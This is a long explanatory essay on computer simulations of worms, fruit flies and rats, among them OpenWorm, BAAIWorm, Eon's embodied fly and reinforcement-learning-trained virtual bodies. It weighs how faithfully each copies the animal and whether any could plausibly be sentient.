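John White and his colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed electron microscope images. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical that acts on another. It also shows 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells, and 2,000 connections to muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the map combines parts of five worms, including a larva and a male.

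A 2025 essay in Asterisk traces attempts to turn the map into a working simulation. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdős modelled the worm's crawling in 1991. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the neurons that control movement, and their worm responded to a virtual poke on the head. Nobody had measured the strengths of the connections, so the team used machine learning to find values that made the model respond as a real worm would. But different sets of values can produce the same response, so a correct response doesn't show that the model works as the worm does. Most later models have the same problem.

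OpenWorm began with a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili posted online in 2010. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, saw the post, and by early 2011 the two had a team. Later that year David Dalrymple, who planned to study living worms by controlling their neurons with light, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012, and the problem remained unsolved in 2025.

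### How OpenWorm works

OpenWorm joins two main programs. One, called c302, builds the nervous system, and the other, Sibernetic, simulates the body and the fluid around it.

A user of c302 chooses which neurons to include and how much detail to give them. The simplest setting uses point neurons, and the most detailed gives each neuron its branching shape and ion channels. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, explain that they built this range because nobody knew how much detail the worm's behaviour would require. The program gives every neuron the same electrical properties. By default, the strength g of a connection depends only on the number of contacts n that the connectome shows between two neurons:

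g = g₀ × n

where g₀ is the strength of one contact. In one of their examples, a pair with 13 contacts has a connection 13 times as strong as a pair with one. A chemical connection inhibits its target if the sending neuron uses GABA, and otherwise excites it.

Sibernetic represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. *From decision to action*, a study that used the same software to simulate a tadpole, describes how springs hold the particles of an elastic body together. Some groups of springs act as muscles and shorten when a signal arrives. The program then calculates the forces the body and the fluid exert on each other.

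c302 calculates the voltage of each muscle cell and the calcium inside it. Sibernetic turns the calcium level into a force that contracts the muscles and bends the worm. In 2018 information travelled only from c302 to Sibernetic, and OpenWorm's 2026 roadmap still listed feedback from the body as a plan. If something squeezes the simulated worm, its body deforms but its neurons don't respond.

The neurons also needed a lot of outside input to produce a crawling pattern. Gleeson and colleagues simulated 39 neurons involved in moving forwards, along with the muscles they control. They gave every connection the same strength and guessed which ones excite and which inhibit. They fed a steady current into two command neurons, and rhythmic pulses into the first two motor neurons and the head muscles. They also added artificial links to imitate the way real motor neurons sense the bending of the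 body. Waves of muscle activity then travelled from head to tail, as in a crawling worm. The simulation shows that wiring like the worm's can pass a rhythm along the body when the rhythm is supplied from outside.

According to OpenWorm (2026), by February 2026 the combined simulation had 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, and a standard run covered 15 milliseconds of simulated time. A real worm crawling at 0.1 mm per second moves about 0.0015 mm in that time. The developers report that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency were within 15% of a real worm's, but they also list the software for checking movement as broken. A 15-millisecond run seems too short to measure the frequency of a crawling wave, so the 15% figure deserves little weight unless it comes from longer runs.

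In *OpenWorm* (2018), Sarma, Lee and colleagues, including project leaders Idili and Larson, called the simulation's level of detail "inadequate for biological research". It mainly lacked realistic ion channels, because researchers had recorded the electrical behaviour of only a small minority of the worm's channels. The team planned to base the rest on similar channels in other animals. OpenWorm's 2026 roadmap would replace the simulation's identical neurons with 128 distinct classes, then add touch, a sense of the body's own bending, and signalling by neuropeptides. The eventual goal is a whole worm of 959 cells, including its gut.

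### BAAIWorm

Mengdi Zhao, Lei Ma and colleagues published BAAIWorm in December 2024. It reuses some of OpenWorm's cell shapes and its model of the body, but its nervous system can respond to its surroundings. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from Ma's institute, describes a loop with these steps:

1. The program works out how much food is near the worm and passes this to the sensory neurons.
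2. Signals spread through the network by way of synapses and gap junctions.
3. The network's output contracts some of the 96 muscles, which bend a body made of 3,341 small four-sided blocks.
4. The program calculates thrust and drag at the body's surface, and the worm moves.
5. The amount of food at the new position changes what the sensory neurons receive.

The institute says the model covers all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list expanding to the complete network as future work, so their figure is more likely to be right. By their standard, a "whole-brain" model needs at least 90% of an animal's neurons, and 136 is 45% of the worm's.

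Each of the 136 neurons has a branching shape, divided into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and the model uses 14 types of ion channel. Zhao and colleagues checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, and set the properties of the others according to their functional group. They then adjusted the connections until the same pairs of neurons tended to be active together as in recordings of real worms. They didn't require each connection to match the chemical its neuron uses, so a connection that excites its target in a worm might inhibit it in the model.

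After the adjustments, the mean squared error was 0.076, so the model's correlation for a typical pair was off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a fairly rough match, and it is a weak test of the model because the adjustments were meant to produce it.

BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards food like a real worm's. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the model neurons' branches, synapses or gap junctions disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement, so the connections contribute to the crawling. But most networks tuned with all their connections in place would do worse without them, and the researchers changed only the model. A more telling test would remove the same neuron from both the model and a living worm, then compare how they crawl.

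| | Real worm | OpenWorm, February 2026 | BAAIWorm, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302, of many types | 302, all identical | 136, with properties set by functional group |
| Connection strengths | Mostly unmeasured | Same amount for every contact | Adjusted to match recorded activity |
| Neuropeptides | More than 300 | None | None |
| What the neurons can sense | Touch, heat, chemicals, posture and more | Nothing | Amount of food nearby |
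| Behaviour | Crawling, feeding, learning, sleep and more | Crawling | Crawling towards food |

### Newer worms

Models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly focused on one part of the problem. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) simplifies the body to 13 rigid rods in a plane. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates, tuned the electrical properties of the cells until the model moved like real worms filmed in oil. In *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (2025), a small network steers the worm using its memory of salt, but the worm is a single point that moves at a constant speed.

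Two others concentrate on the nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backing up. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) simulates how a stimulus spreads through the worm's neurons, excluding the small separate network in its throat. Each simulated neuron has one smoothly varying voltage and no branches, because most of the worm's neurons seem to send graded signals instead of sharp pulses. The usual point neuron, which fires at a threshold, is therefore a poor model of most of them.

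*Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) let the body affect the neurons before BAAIWorm did. It connected 279 neurons to muscles and converted forces on the body back into neural activity. A later thesis, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, builds a similar model from exchangeable parts, and its worm crawls forwards or backwards in response to forces or stimulation of its neurons. The thesis's model has the complete connectome, while BAAIWorm has finer detail in fewer cells, so which simulation is better depends on whether completeness or detail matters more.

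Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict how each neuron's activity would change. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds, and extending them to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Such a network could simulate the worm's neural activity very well without being an emulation, because nothing in it has to work as a neuron does.

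### Why the wiring diagram was not enough

A connectome shows where neurons touch, but not how much effect each contact has. Suppose a neuron that starts a retreat receives ten contacts from neuron A and two from neuron B. Under OpenWorm's rule, A has five times as much influence as B. But with the same wiring, if each of B's contacts is ten times as effective as each of A's, B has twice as much influence as A, and the worm may retreat in response to different things. If A inhibits its target, activity in A will prevent a retreat instead of causing one.

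Measuring these effects is slow. Electron microscopes can only image dead, sliced tissue. According to the Asterisk essay, recording neurons' electrical properties meant placing an electrode on each cell, and researchers could manage about three cells at once. Wiring also varies between worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same sex and age. Both animals still behave like worms, so many individual connections may not matter much, or differences in one place may make up for differences in another. Nobody yet knows what this variation implies for simulations.

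Many signals don't travel along the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides that drift through the body and act on any cell with a matching receptor, over periods from seconds to hours. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) mapped which neurons could influence one another in this way. Their network has distinct modules, as well as "hub" neurons that contain many neuropeptide packets and have many neuropeptide connections. OpenWorm's roadmap lists 31,479 of these interactions to add, while the 1986 wiring map has about 5,000 chemical synapses. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field and found that no worm simulation included neuropeptides.

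Randi and colleagues (2023) measured how signals spread between neurons in the worm's head. They activated the neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted. Many of the fast effects depended on the packets that release neuropeptides, so these chemicals act quickly as well as slowly adjusting the worm's overall state. This is the strongest evidence that a modeller can't predict from the connectome alone what the worm's neurons will do.

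OpenWorm's developers plan to test a new version of their model against Randi and colleagues' measurements. To pass, it must reach a correlation above 0.5 between the simulated and measured influence of one neuron on another. That would be progress, but a model that just passed would account for only about a quarter of the variation between pairs of neurons (0.5² = 0.25).

These findings don't necessarily mean that a simulation needs finer detail. A modeller can represent a neuropeptide with one number for its concentration and another for its effect on each neuron, even if the neurons have no shape. BAAIWorm simulates tiny segments of each neuron but leaves out neuropeptides, while a much coarser model could include them. The difficulty is finding tens of thousands of unknown values. Haspel and colleagues (2023) proposed doing this by systematically stimulating every neuron, which they expected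 to take thousands of hours of experiments. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that researchers would need to run several kinds of experiment on the same animal and repeat them on many animals.

### What each view implies about BAAIWorm

For people who think that no digital simulation can be sentient, the detail of BAAIWorm's neurons doesn't matter. On Seth's view, the problem is that it has no living body. It has muscles but no metabolism, so it doesn't need the food it crawls towards. Adding a simulated gut, as OpenWorm intends, wouldn't help, because the gut would keep nothing alive. On Tononi's view, the problem is the computer that BAAIWorm runs on. A physical network of 302 units might avoid that problem, but building one would require connection strengths that nobody has measured, which OpenWorm also lacks. A network wired from the connectome alone could have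 a different experience from the worm's, or none.

Chalmers's principle applies to systems with the same fine-grained organisation, and BAAIWorm's organisation is far from a real worm's. It lacks more than half of the worm's neurons, its connections are adjusted guesses, and it can do only a small part of what a worm can. So the principle gives no reason to think that BAAIWorm feels anything. Even if real worms turned out to be sentient, that would tell us very little about BAAIWorm.

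Neuromodulators are the omission that matters most for sentience. Mandelbaum suggested that a copy without them might lose whatever makes a sensation unpleasant, and evidence from real worms gives this some support. Serotonin makes a feeding worm more sensitive to octanol, and neuropeptides help end the long run that follows an electric shock. If any of the worm's states feel bad, the states behind these responses are plausible examples. Someone who wanted to copy the worm without risking copying its suffering might therefore prefer to leave these chemicals out.

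A cautious person might still apply Sandberg's rule and treat BAAIWorm like a nematode, since it copies real cells in some detail.

If sentience depends on functional architecture, BAAIWorm is a weak candidate, because it has feedback but few of the other indicators that Butlin, Long and colleagues list. Nobody has shown that it has competing modules, a workspace, or a process that monitors its own perceptions, and it does not learn from experience. The simulated fly with a one-message workspace meets more of the indicators, though it contains no neurons. Adding neurons to BAAIWorm might not help it meet more of them, because researchers have found no evidence of selective attention in real worms either. Even a perfect emulation could lack the architecture these theories require, because the worm itself may lack it.

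Tomasik would probably give BAAIWorm a little weight, because it has a goal that someone could frustrate by removing the food. It is harder to say that anything is bad for it, since it doesn't respond to injury. The Hiroshima worm of 2004 was much simpler but responded to a poke. OpenWorm's worm, as its developers described it in February 2026, has no goal and no way to sense damage. On this view, the ecologist's sheep, which flees from wolves using a position and an energy score, might count for more than OpenWorm's worm, which has 302 neurons and 100,000 particles.

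## What simulated flies reproduce and what they leave out

Worm models struggle partly because nobody has measured how strong the worm's connections are. Simulated flies do better in one respect, even though the fruit fly has far more neurons and its connection strengths are also unmeasured. A very simple model wired from a fly's connectome correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly start feeding, although nobody tuned its connections one by one.

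### A brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult female fly. They are all point neurons with the same electrical properties. When a neuron fires, it changes the input I of every neuron it connects to:

change in I = ±0.275 × n millivolts

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons. The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues took the signs from computer predictions of the chemical each neuron releases.

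A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts. A signal arriving through 100 excitatory synapses makes the input jump by 27.5 millivolts, but the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. One such signal isn't enough to make the neuron fire, but two arriving together are.

Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number themselves, the 0.275. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthparts, towards food. OpenWorm's program also bases connection strength on the number of contacts, but its developers wanted to make a body crawl. Shiu and colleagues set themselves the easier task of working out which neurons carry a signal from the taste organs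 to the mouth.

The wiring matters for this task. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations that used randomly shuffled strengths.

### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with their experiments. The predictions were mostly simple claims about taste and grooming, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to extend its proboscis, so the 91% doesn't measure how accurately the model copies a fly's brain.

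In the largest test, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the 95% accuracy that Futurism reported for the simulated fly's "motor behavior". But only 14 of the types lift the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no lift" would have been right 87% of the time. The model's identification of 10 of those 14, with one false positive, is more impressive. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this test was 84%.

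Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to slightly salty food. The model's best result was predicting that these neurons would instead discourage feeding, but wouldn't stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

The model's predictions were wrong for some inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until activated, which often leaves an inhibitory neuron with nothing to inhibit. Its prediction was also wrong for a neuron that probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. It treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as if they simply excited their targets. If Mandelbaum is right that such chemicals help make experiences pleasant or unpleasant, the model omits much of what matters for sentience.

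The model reproduces something like a trade-off, because adding a bitter taste to sugar reduces the activity of the motor neuron MN9. But the bitter signal simply suppresses the feeding signal shortly before it reaches the motor neurons. Like the worm's response to octanol, this needs no feeling, and there is no evidence in the model that the fly compares the two tastes by how pleasant they are.

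### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this brain model to a simulated body. In the company's video, a fly follows a taste trail towards slices of banana, stops to wipe virtual dust off itself, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

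1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, aDN1 starts grooming and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Body controllers, which learned to imitate real flies, turn these signals into movements of a body with 87 joints.
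5. The movement changes what the senses detect.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each event affects the senses and how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They compare this approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

The fly can also see, in a limited sense. A separate network imitates the motion-detecting part of the visual system and passes its activity to the brain model. Eon calls these signals "somewhat decorative", because they don't yet have much influence on what the fly does. An approaching object can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the engineers haven't given the body an escape response. Eon also says that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that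 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Eon models the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, which signals from a bitten leg would normally pass through. That may be a serious omission. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026. In this map, sensory neurons mostly influence the motor neurons of their own body part. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, thinks these local loops probably drive most actions, with the brain acting more as a supervisor. If so, Eon's trained controllers replace the circuits that drive most of a fly's actions.

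### Was it an upload?

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly "a copy of a biological brain", and chief executive Michael Andregg seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, responded with *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

The foundation argues that walking and grooming are already built into the simulated body, so even random signals could produce convincing steps. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at any moment. It says an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire as they do in a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing a task. It also asks whether the digital fly has a working internal compass, changes its behaviour with its internal state, and carries the memories of a particular individual.

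The criticism is right about walking but less convincing about feeding, because Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test shows that the real connection strengths matter there. But they ran that test on the brain model alone. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network connected to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly. The article is mainly about a fly body that walks under the control of a worm's connectome. Eon could test Turaga's suggestion by running the whole loop with shuffled connections. If that fly still found the banana, the connectome would be contributing very little.

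Shiu accepts that the simulated fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The word "upload" also suggests a copy of an individual. The wiring comes from one female fly, but the model gives every synapse the same strength, so it has probably lost most of whatever she had learned. The simulated fly is also far from meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion 4, which requires the species' full range of behaviour and learning.

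According to Gizmodo, Eon believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious. Chalmers's argument supports this belief, but it gives no reason to think that Eon's current simulated fly is conscious, because the model copies so little of how a fly's brain works.

### Parking cars and playing *Doom*

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September, presents the finished map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord and sorts their neurons into 11,691 types. The map contains 124 million synaptic connections (Innovate UK, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). Researchers cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, which seven electron microscopes took a year to image. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First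 complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). A programmer can use the map to follow a signal from the eye to the leg.

Programmers got simulated flies to play video games within days. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes one fly that solves a Rubik's Cube, another that dances to "YMCA", and a third that parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts. Mark Unthank, who built the parking fly, said the general aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do".

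We learn little about flies from these skills. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was overtrained on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of vision. Some programmers trained a flexible second network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it did the task. Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in those cases. Infobae reports that a fly network that sorted emails was only about 80% as accurate as a small conventional neural network.

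The demonstrations most relevant to sentience deliver rewards and punishments. Wormuth's *Doom* fly receives a dopamine signal when it kills an enemy and a punishment pulse when its character is hurt. He told reporters that it had killed an enemy but that he didn't think it had learned that killing was the way to win. He also built Stonkfly, which trades cryptocurrency. Profits stimulate 15 of its neurons, and losses stimulate two neurons linked to aversive responses.

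A strange trigger, such as a fall in the price of bitcoin, isn't a good reason to dismiss the possibility that a simulated fly suffers. In an accurate copy of a fly, activity in these neurons would have the same effects whether an electric shock or a bad trade had caused it. A better reason to dismiss it is that the simulations lack most of those effects. In the *Doom* fly, the pulse is meant to change connections so that the fly learns, but there is no proof that it does. If it did, Tomasik would probably give the fly a little more weight, because the signal would then do part of what punishment does in an animal.

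### Mineault's denial and Webb's unease

When people compared demonstrations of virtual fly brains to torture, Mineault denied that these brains are conscious. His technical points show that the simulations copy little of a living fly, which is a strong answer to anyone who expects sentience to come from accurate copying. But someone like Tomasik could accept all of these points and still give the simulated fly a tiny moral weight. Anyone who flatly denies that the simulations are conscious also needs a view about what consciousness requires.

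Webb doesn't think a fly is trapped and suffering inside the software either. He sees sentience as a scale on which ants are only slightly above rocks. But he is uneasy that people are treating the connectome without respect, because it comes from a living animal and he thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from something like it. He worries about what people who treat a fly's wiring as a toy will do with a cat's or a human baby's. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, but he would like people to start practising respect and gratitude, even in small ways.

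Webb and Mineault therefore disagree less than their tones suggest. Webb worries mostly about people's habits, and that worry would remain even if someone proved that the simulated fly felt nothing. It matters more if carelessness about flies spreads to other animals. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since scientists have bred and killed many millions of living fruit flies while accepting legal protection for mice and cats. Software could be different, because a copy of a cat's brain might look much like a copy of a fly's to its user.

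### Janelia's fly

At a neuroscience meeting in Washington in November 2026, researchers from Janelia showed a model that relies much less on a ready-made body controller. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the researchers reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and joined it to the matching cells in a map of the nerve cord. They connected each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals to the brain.

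The researchers used machine learning to work out how the neurons might coordinate movement. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like that seen in living flies making similar movements. Activating the same simulated neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

This is closer to what Carboncopies asked for, because it compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. The match is strong evidence if the researchers didn't use those recordings in training, and much weaker if they did. An earlier model from Janelia and the University of Tübingen, which Eon borrowed for its fly's vision, had an encouraging result. After the researchers trained it to detect moving objects, its neurons' activity matched recordings from real flies. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who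 helped to build the connectome behind the new model, called the approach very promising and was looking forward to trying the model once it was released. But walking is only a small part of what a fly does, and the tests Janelia presented don't concern pain, hunger or learning.

### Checking a simulated fly for markers

Eon's fly is the most useful one to check for the markers found in living flies, because its makers have described several of its behaviours in detail and listed what is missing. They don't report any of the tests for those markers, so the answers below are inferences from how the model works.

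| What living flies do | Would Eon's fly do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One bump of brain activity tracks their direction and can hold in the dark | Possibly | The connectome includes the compass neurons, and a similar model has reproduced their activity |
| Hunger makes them less likely to jump from heat, but only with the brain attached | No | It has no hunger and no escape movement |
| Repeated shadows drive them from food, and more shadows keep them away longer | No | Vision barely affects its behaviour, and it has no lasting internal state |
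| Their response to a threat depends on their state, and clipped wings can make them avoid light | No | It can't flee, and Eon describes no signal that would tell the brain about damaged wings |
| They learn to avoid a smell that came before a shock | No | Its connections never change |
| They become hypersensitive to 38 °C after losing a leg | No | It has no nerve cord, and its neurons can't die or become more sensitive |
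| γ-oryzanol makes them avoid light less | No | It has no drug receptors and no aversion to light |

Eon's simulated fly therefore shows almost none of the behaviour that might persuade someone that real flies are sentient. As with nematodes, the absence of such behaviour is only weak evidence that the simulated fly feels nothing. But without evidence from behaviour, the case for its sentience would have to rest on its wiring, which is a crude copy of a real fly's.

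The compass would be the easiest marker to test. A researcher could turn the fly, switch off its vision and see whether the activity stays in place for 30 seconds. The simulated neurons would have to keep one another active, because each neuron's voltage fades within a fraction of a second. Even if the simulation passed, that would be weak evidence of feeling, for the same reason that the compass is weak evidence in living flies.

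Newer models remove some of the obstacles. The male connectome includes the nerve cord, so a programmer could use it to simulate the loss of a leg. The programmer would still have to add the death of inhibitory neurons and the role of astrocytes. The *Doom* fly's connections can change, but an earlier version failed its conditioning tests.

The shadow test shows that markers of sentience depend only loosely on a simulation's detail. An agent-based fly with one extra variable would pass, while Eon's fly, with about 140,000 neurons, would probably fail. But the simple fly's success would be little evidence of sentience, because a programmer would have built in the behavior.

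Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number in their brain model, using a single feeding response, so nobody has trained it to act hurt or afraid. If a later version had hunger and changeable connections but still no such training, and it began to protect an injured antenna, that would be more interesting than the same behaviour in a network trained on films of injured flies. The researchers would still need to check whether the brain model had caused the behaviour, because Eon's body controllers learned their movements from real flies. They could record the neurons that start grooming and see whether those neurons stayed active after the injury.

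## Virtual animals moved by trained controllers

The controllers that move the body of Eon's fly come from research in which scientists build an accurate body for a simulated animal and train an artificial network to move it, without copying any neurons. The results often look lifelike, and in one case the network's activity also resembles activity in a rat's brain.

### How the training works

The virtual animal's body is a set of rigid parts linked by joints inside a physics program, usually MuJoCo. Many times a second, the program calculates what the animal would sense, such as its joint angles and the pressure on its feet. The controller turns these readings into a command for each joint, and the program calculates how the body moves in response, allowing for gravity, friction and collisions.

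The training program gives every step a score, called the reward, and gradually changes the network's connections to increase the total. This method is reinforcement learning, and the quantity it tries to increase is

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. As in the formula for prediction error, γ discounts later rewards. E is the average over many attempts, which differ because the network varies its commands at random. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this total from the animal's current situation. If a stretch of movement brings more reward than the critic predicted, the training program makes the commands that produced it more likely.

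To make a virtual animal move like a real one, researchers reward it according to how closely it matches a recording. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained a virtual rat with five rewards. In the first four, d is the difference between the virtual rat and the real one.

| What the reward concerns | Formula |
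|---|---|
| Position of the whole body along the ground | exp(−100d²) |
| Speed at which the joints turn | exp(−0.1d²) |
| Position of the ends of the limbs | exp(−400d²) |
| Orientation of the body | exp(−2d²) |
| Force used | −0.015 × the average squared force |

The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, so each of the first four rewards is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the match gets worse. A position error of 0.1, in the program's units, gives a reward of 0.37, and an error of 0.2 gives only 0.02. The network runs 50 times a second and γ is 0.95, so a reward counts for half as much if it comes about a quarter of a second later, and for only 8% as much after a full second. Rewards further ahead than that have almost no effect on the training.

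### The virtual rodent

The first version of this rat had to solve problems instead of copying recordings. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) based its body on measurements of laboratory rats and gave it a low-resolution camera on its head and touch sensors in its paws. A single network learned to jump gaps in a corridor, collect blue orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice with 0.8 seconds between taps. Only the camera image indicated which task it faced. Its stride rate when galloping matched a real rat's, although none of the rewards concerned how rats move.

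For the 2024 version, Aldarondo and colleagues recorded seven rats for 607 hours in a round arena, with Cheerios hung on strings to encourage them to move. Six cameras tracked 23 points on each rat's body. Electrodes recorded neurons in either the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. The researchers trained the network on more than 800 five-second clips.

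At each step the network receives the state of its own body and the real rat's upcoming movements, usually for the next tenth of a second. It must calculate the joint forces that would produce those movements. This is called inverse dynamics because it reverses the usual calculation of movements from forces. If the virtual rat strays too far from the recording, the program stops the attempt and starts again. After two or three days of training, the network could also imitate movements that were not in its training clips.

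The researchers then fitted statistical models to predict how often each of the real rats' neurons fired in every 20 milliseconds. Each model used one set of measurements, such as joint angles, joint speeds, forces or the activity of one layer of the virtual rat's network. They tested the models on recordings they hadn't used for fitting. In both brain regions, the network's activity predicted the neurons' firing better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. Networks that imitated rats more accurately also tended to have activity more like the rats' own.

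In *Author Correction* (2025), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues reported that a bug had made them discard many good recordings. They raised the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and said their findings hadn't changed.

The network probably matched the neurons so well because it had learned how a rat's body responds to forces. When Aldarondo and colleagues trained networks on bodies with between half and twice the normal mass, the networks often imitated the rats less accurately and predicted their neurons less well. Networks that learned to forecast the result of a command, or to forecast future movements from past ones, also predicted the neurons less well.

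### The virtual fly

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fruit fly with 67 rigid parts from microscope images of a female, and added forces for air flowing over the wings and for feet sticking to surfaces. One neural network learned to make it walk from about 64 minutes of recordings. Another learned to make it fly from about 43 seconds of recordings of a larger species of fruit fly.

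Both networks follow steering commands that specify how the fly's position and orientation should change. When the researchers tested flight on new routes, the typical position error was 0.25 mm, less than a tenth of the fly's length. The walking fly learned to grip with the feet that were on the ground, though training did not explicitly reward gripping.

The researchers trained another network to steer the fly by sight as it flew over bumps and through a winding trench. If the fly touched the terrain, the attempt ended with no further reward.

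Vaxenburg and colleagues suggested adding muscles and a connectome. The 2026 Janelia model adds both for the legs, and *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) also replaces simple joint motors with muscles. Neither change gives the simulated fly injuries or a need for food.

### What is inside a trained animal

| | Rodent, 2019 | Rodent, 2024 | Fly, 2025 |
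|---|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Solving four tasks | Matching a real rat | Matching real flies, or flying past obstacles |
| What sets its course | Its own network | The recording of the rat | Steering commands, or a network that uses vision |
| Memory in the network | Over several seconds | In the best versions | None |
| Prediction of reward in the finished network | Yes | No | No |
| Hunger or lasting damage | None | None | None |

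The orbs that the 2019 rodent collects aren't food, and it doesn't weaken if it misses them. The 2024 rodent is penalized for using force, which is the nearest thing it has to physical strain, but the penalty doesn't make it tired. A programmer could disable one of the fly's joints as a crude injury. The controller would detect that the joint had stopped moving, but it would have no incentive to protect the leg.

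The 2024 virtual rodent would probably limp if researchers gave it a recording of a limping rat to imitate, even though its own leg was uninjured. Both the limp and the reason for it would come from the real rat.

The simulated fly's networks can't have a lasting mood, because each command depends only on their input at that moment. Ten near misses with a wall would leave no trace in the networks, although the way the fly steers away from walls in flight might look like fear. In real flies, repeated shadows have a lasting effect.

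### Could training reward be felt?

As in many training methods, the network never receives the reward as an input. Aldarondo and colleagues still recorded a "fictive reward" when they tested the trained rodent, but replacing every value with zero would not have changed how the rodent moved. There is therefore no good reason to think that the reward feels like anything to the rodent after training.

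During training the reward does affect behaviour, but only after a delay, and it affects all copies of the animal together. Four thousand copies of the rodent practised at the same time. Each update to the network used 256 stretches of movement lasting 0.4 seconds each, about 100 seconds in total, and strengthened the half that had gone better than the critic predicted. When a copy stumbled, the reward did not immediately change how it behaved, but later updates made all the copies slightly less likely to stumble.

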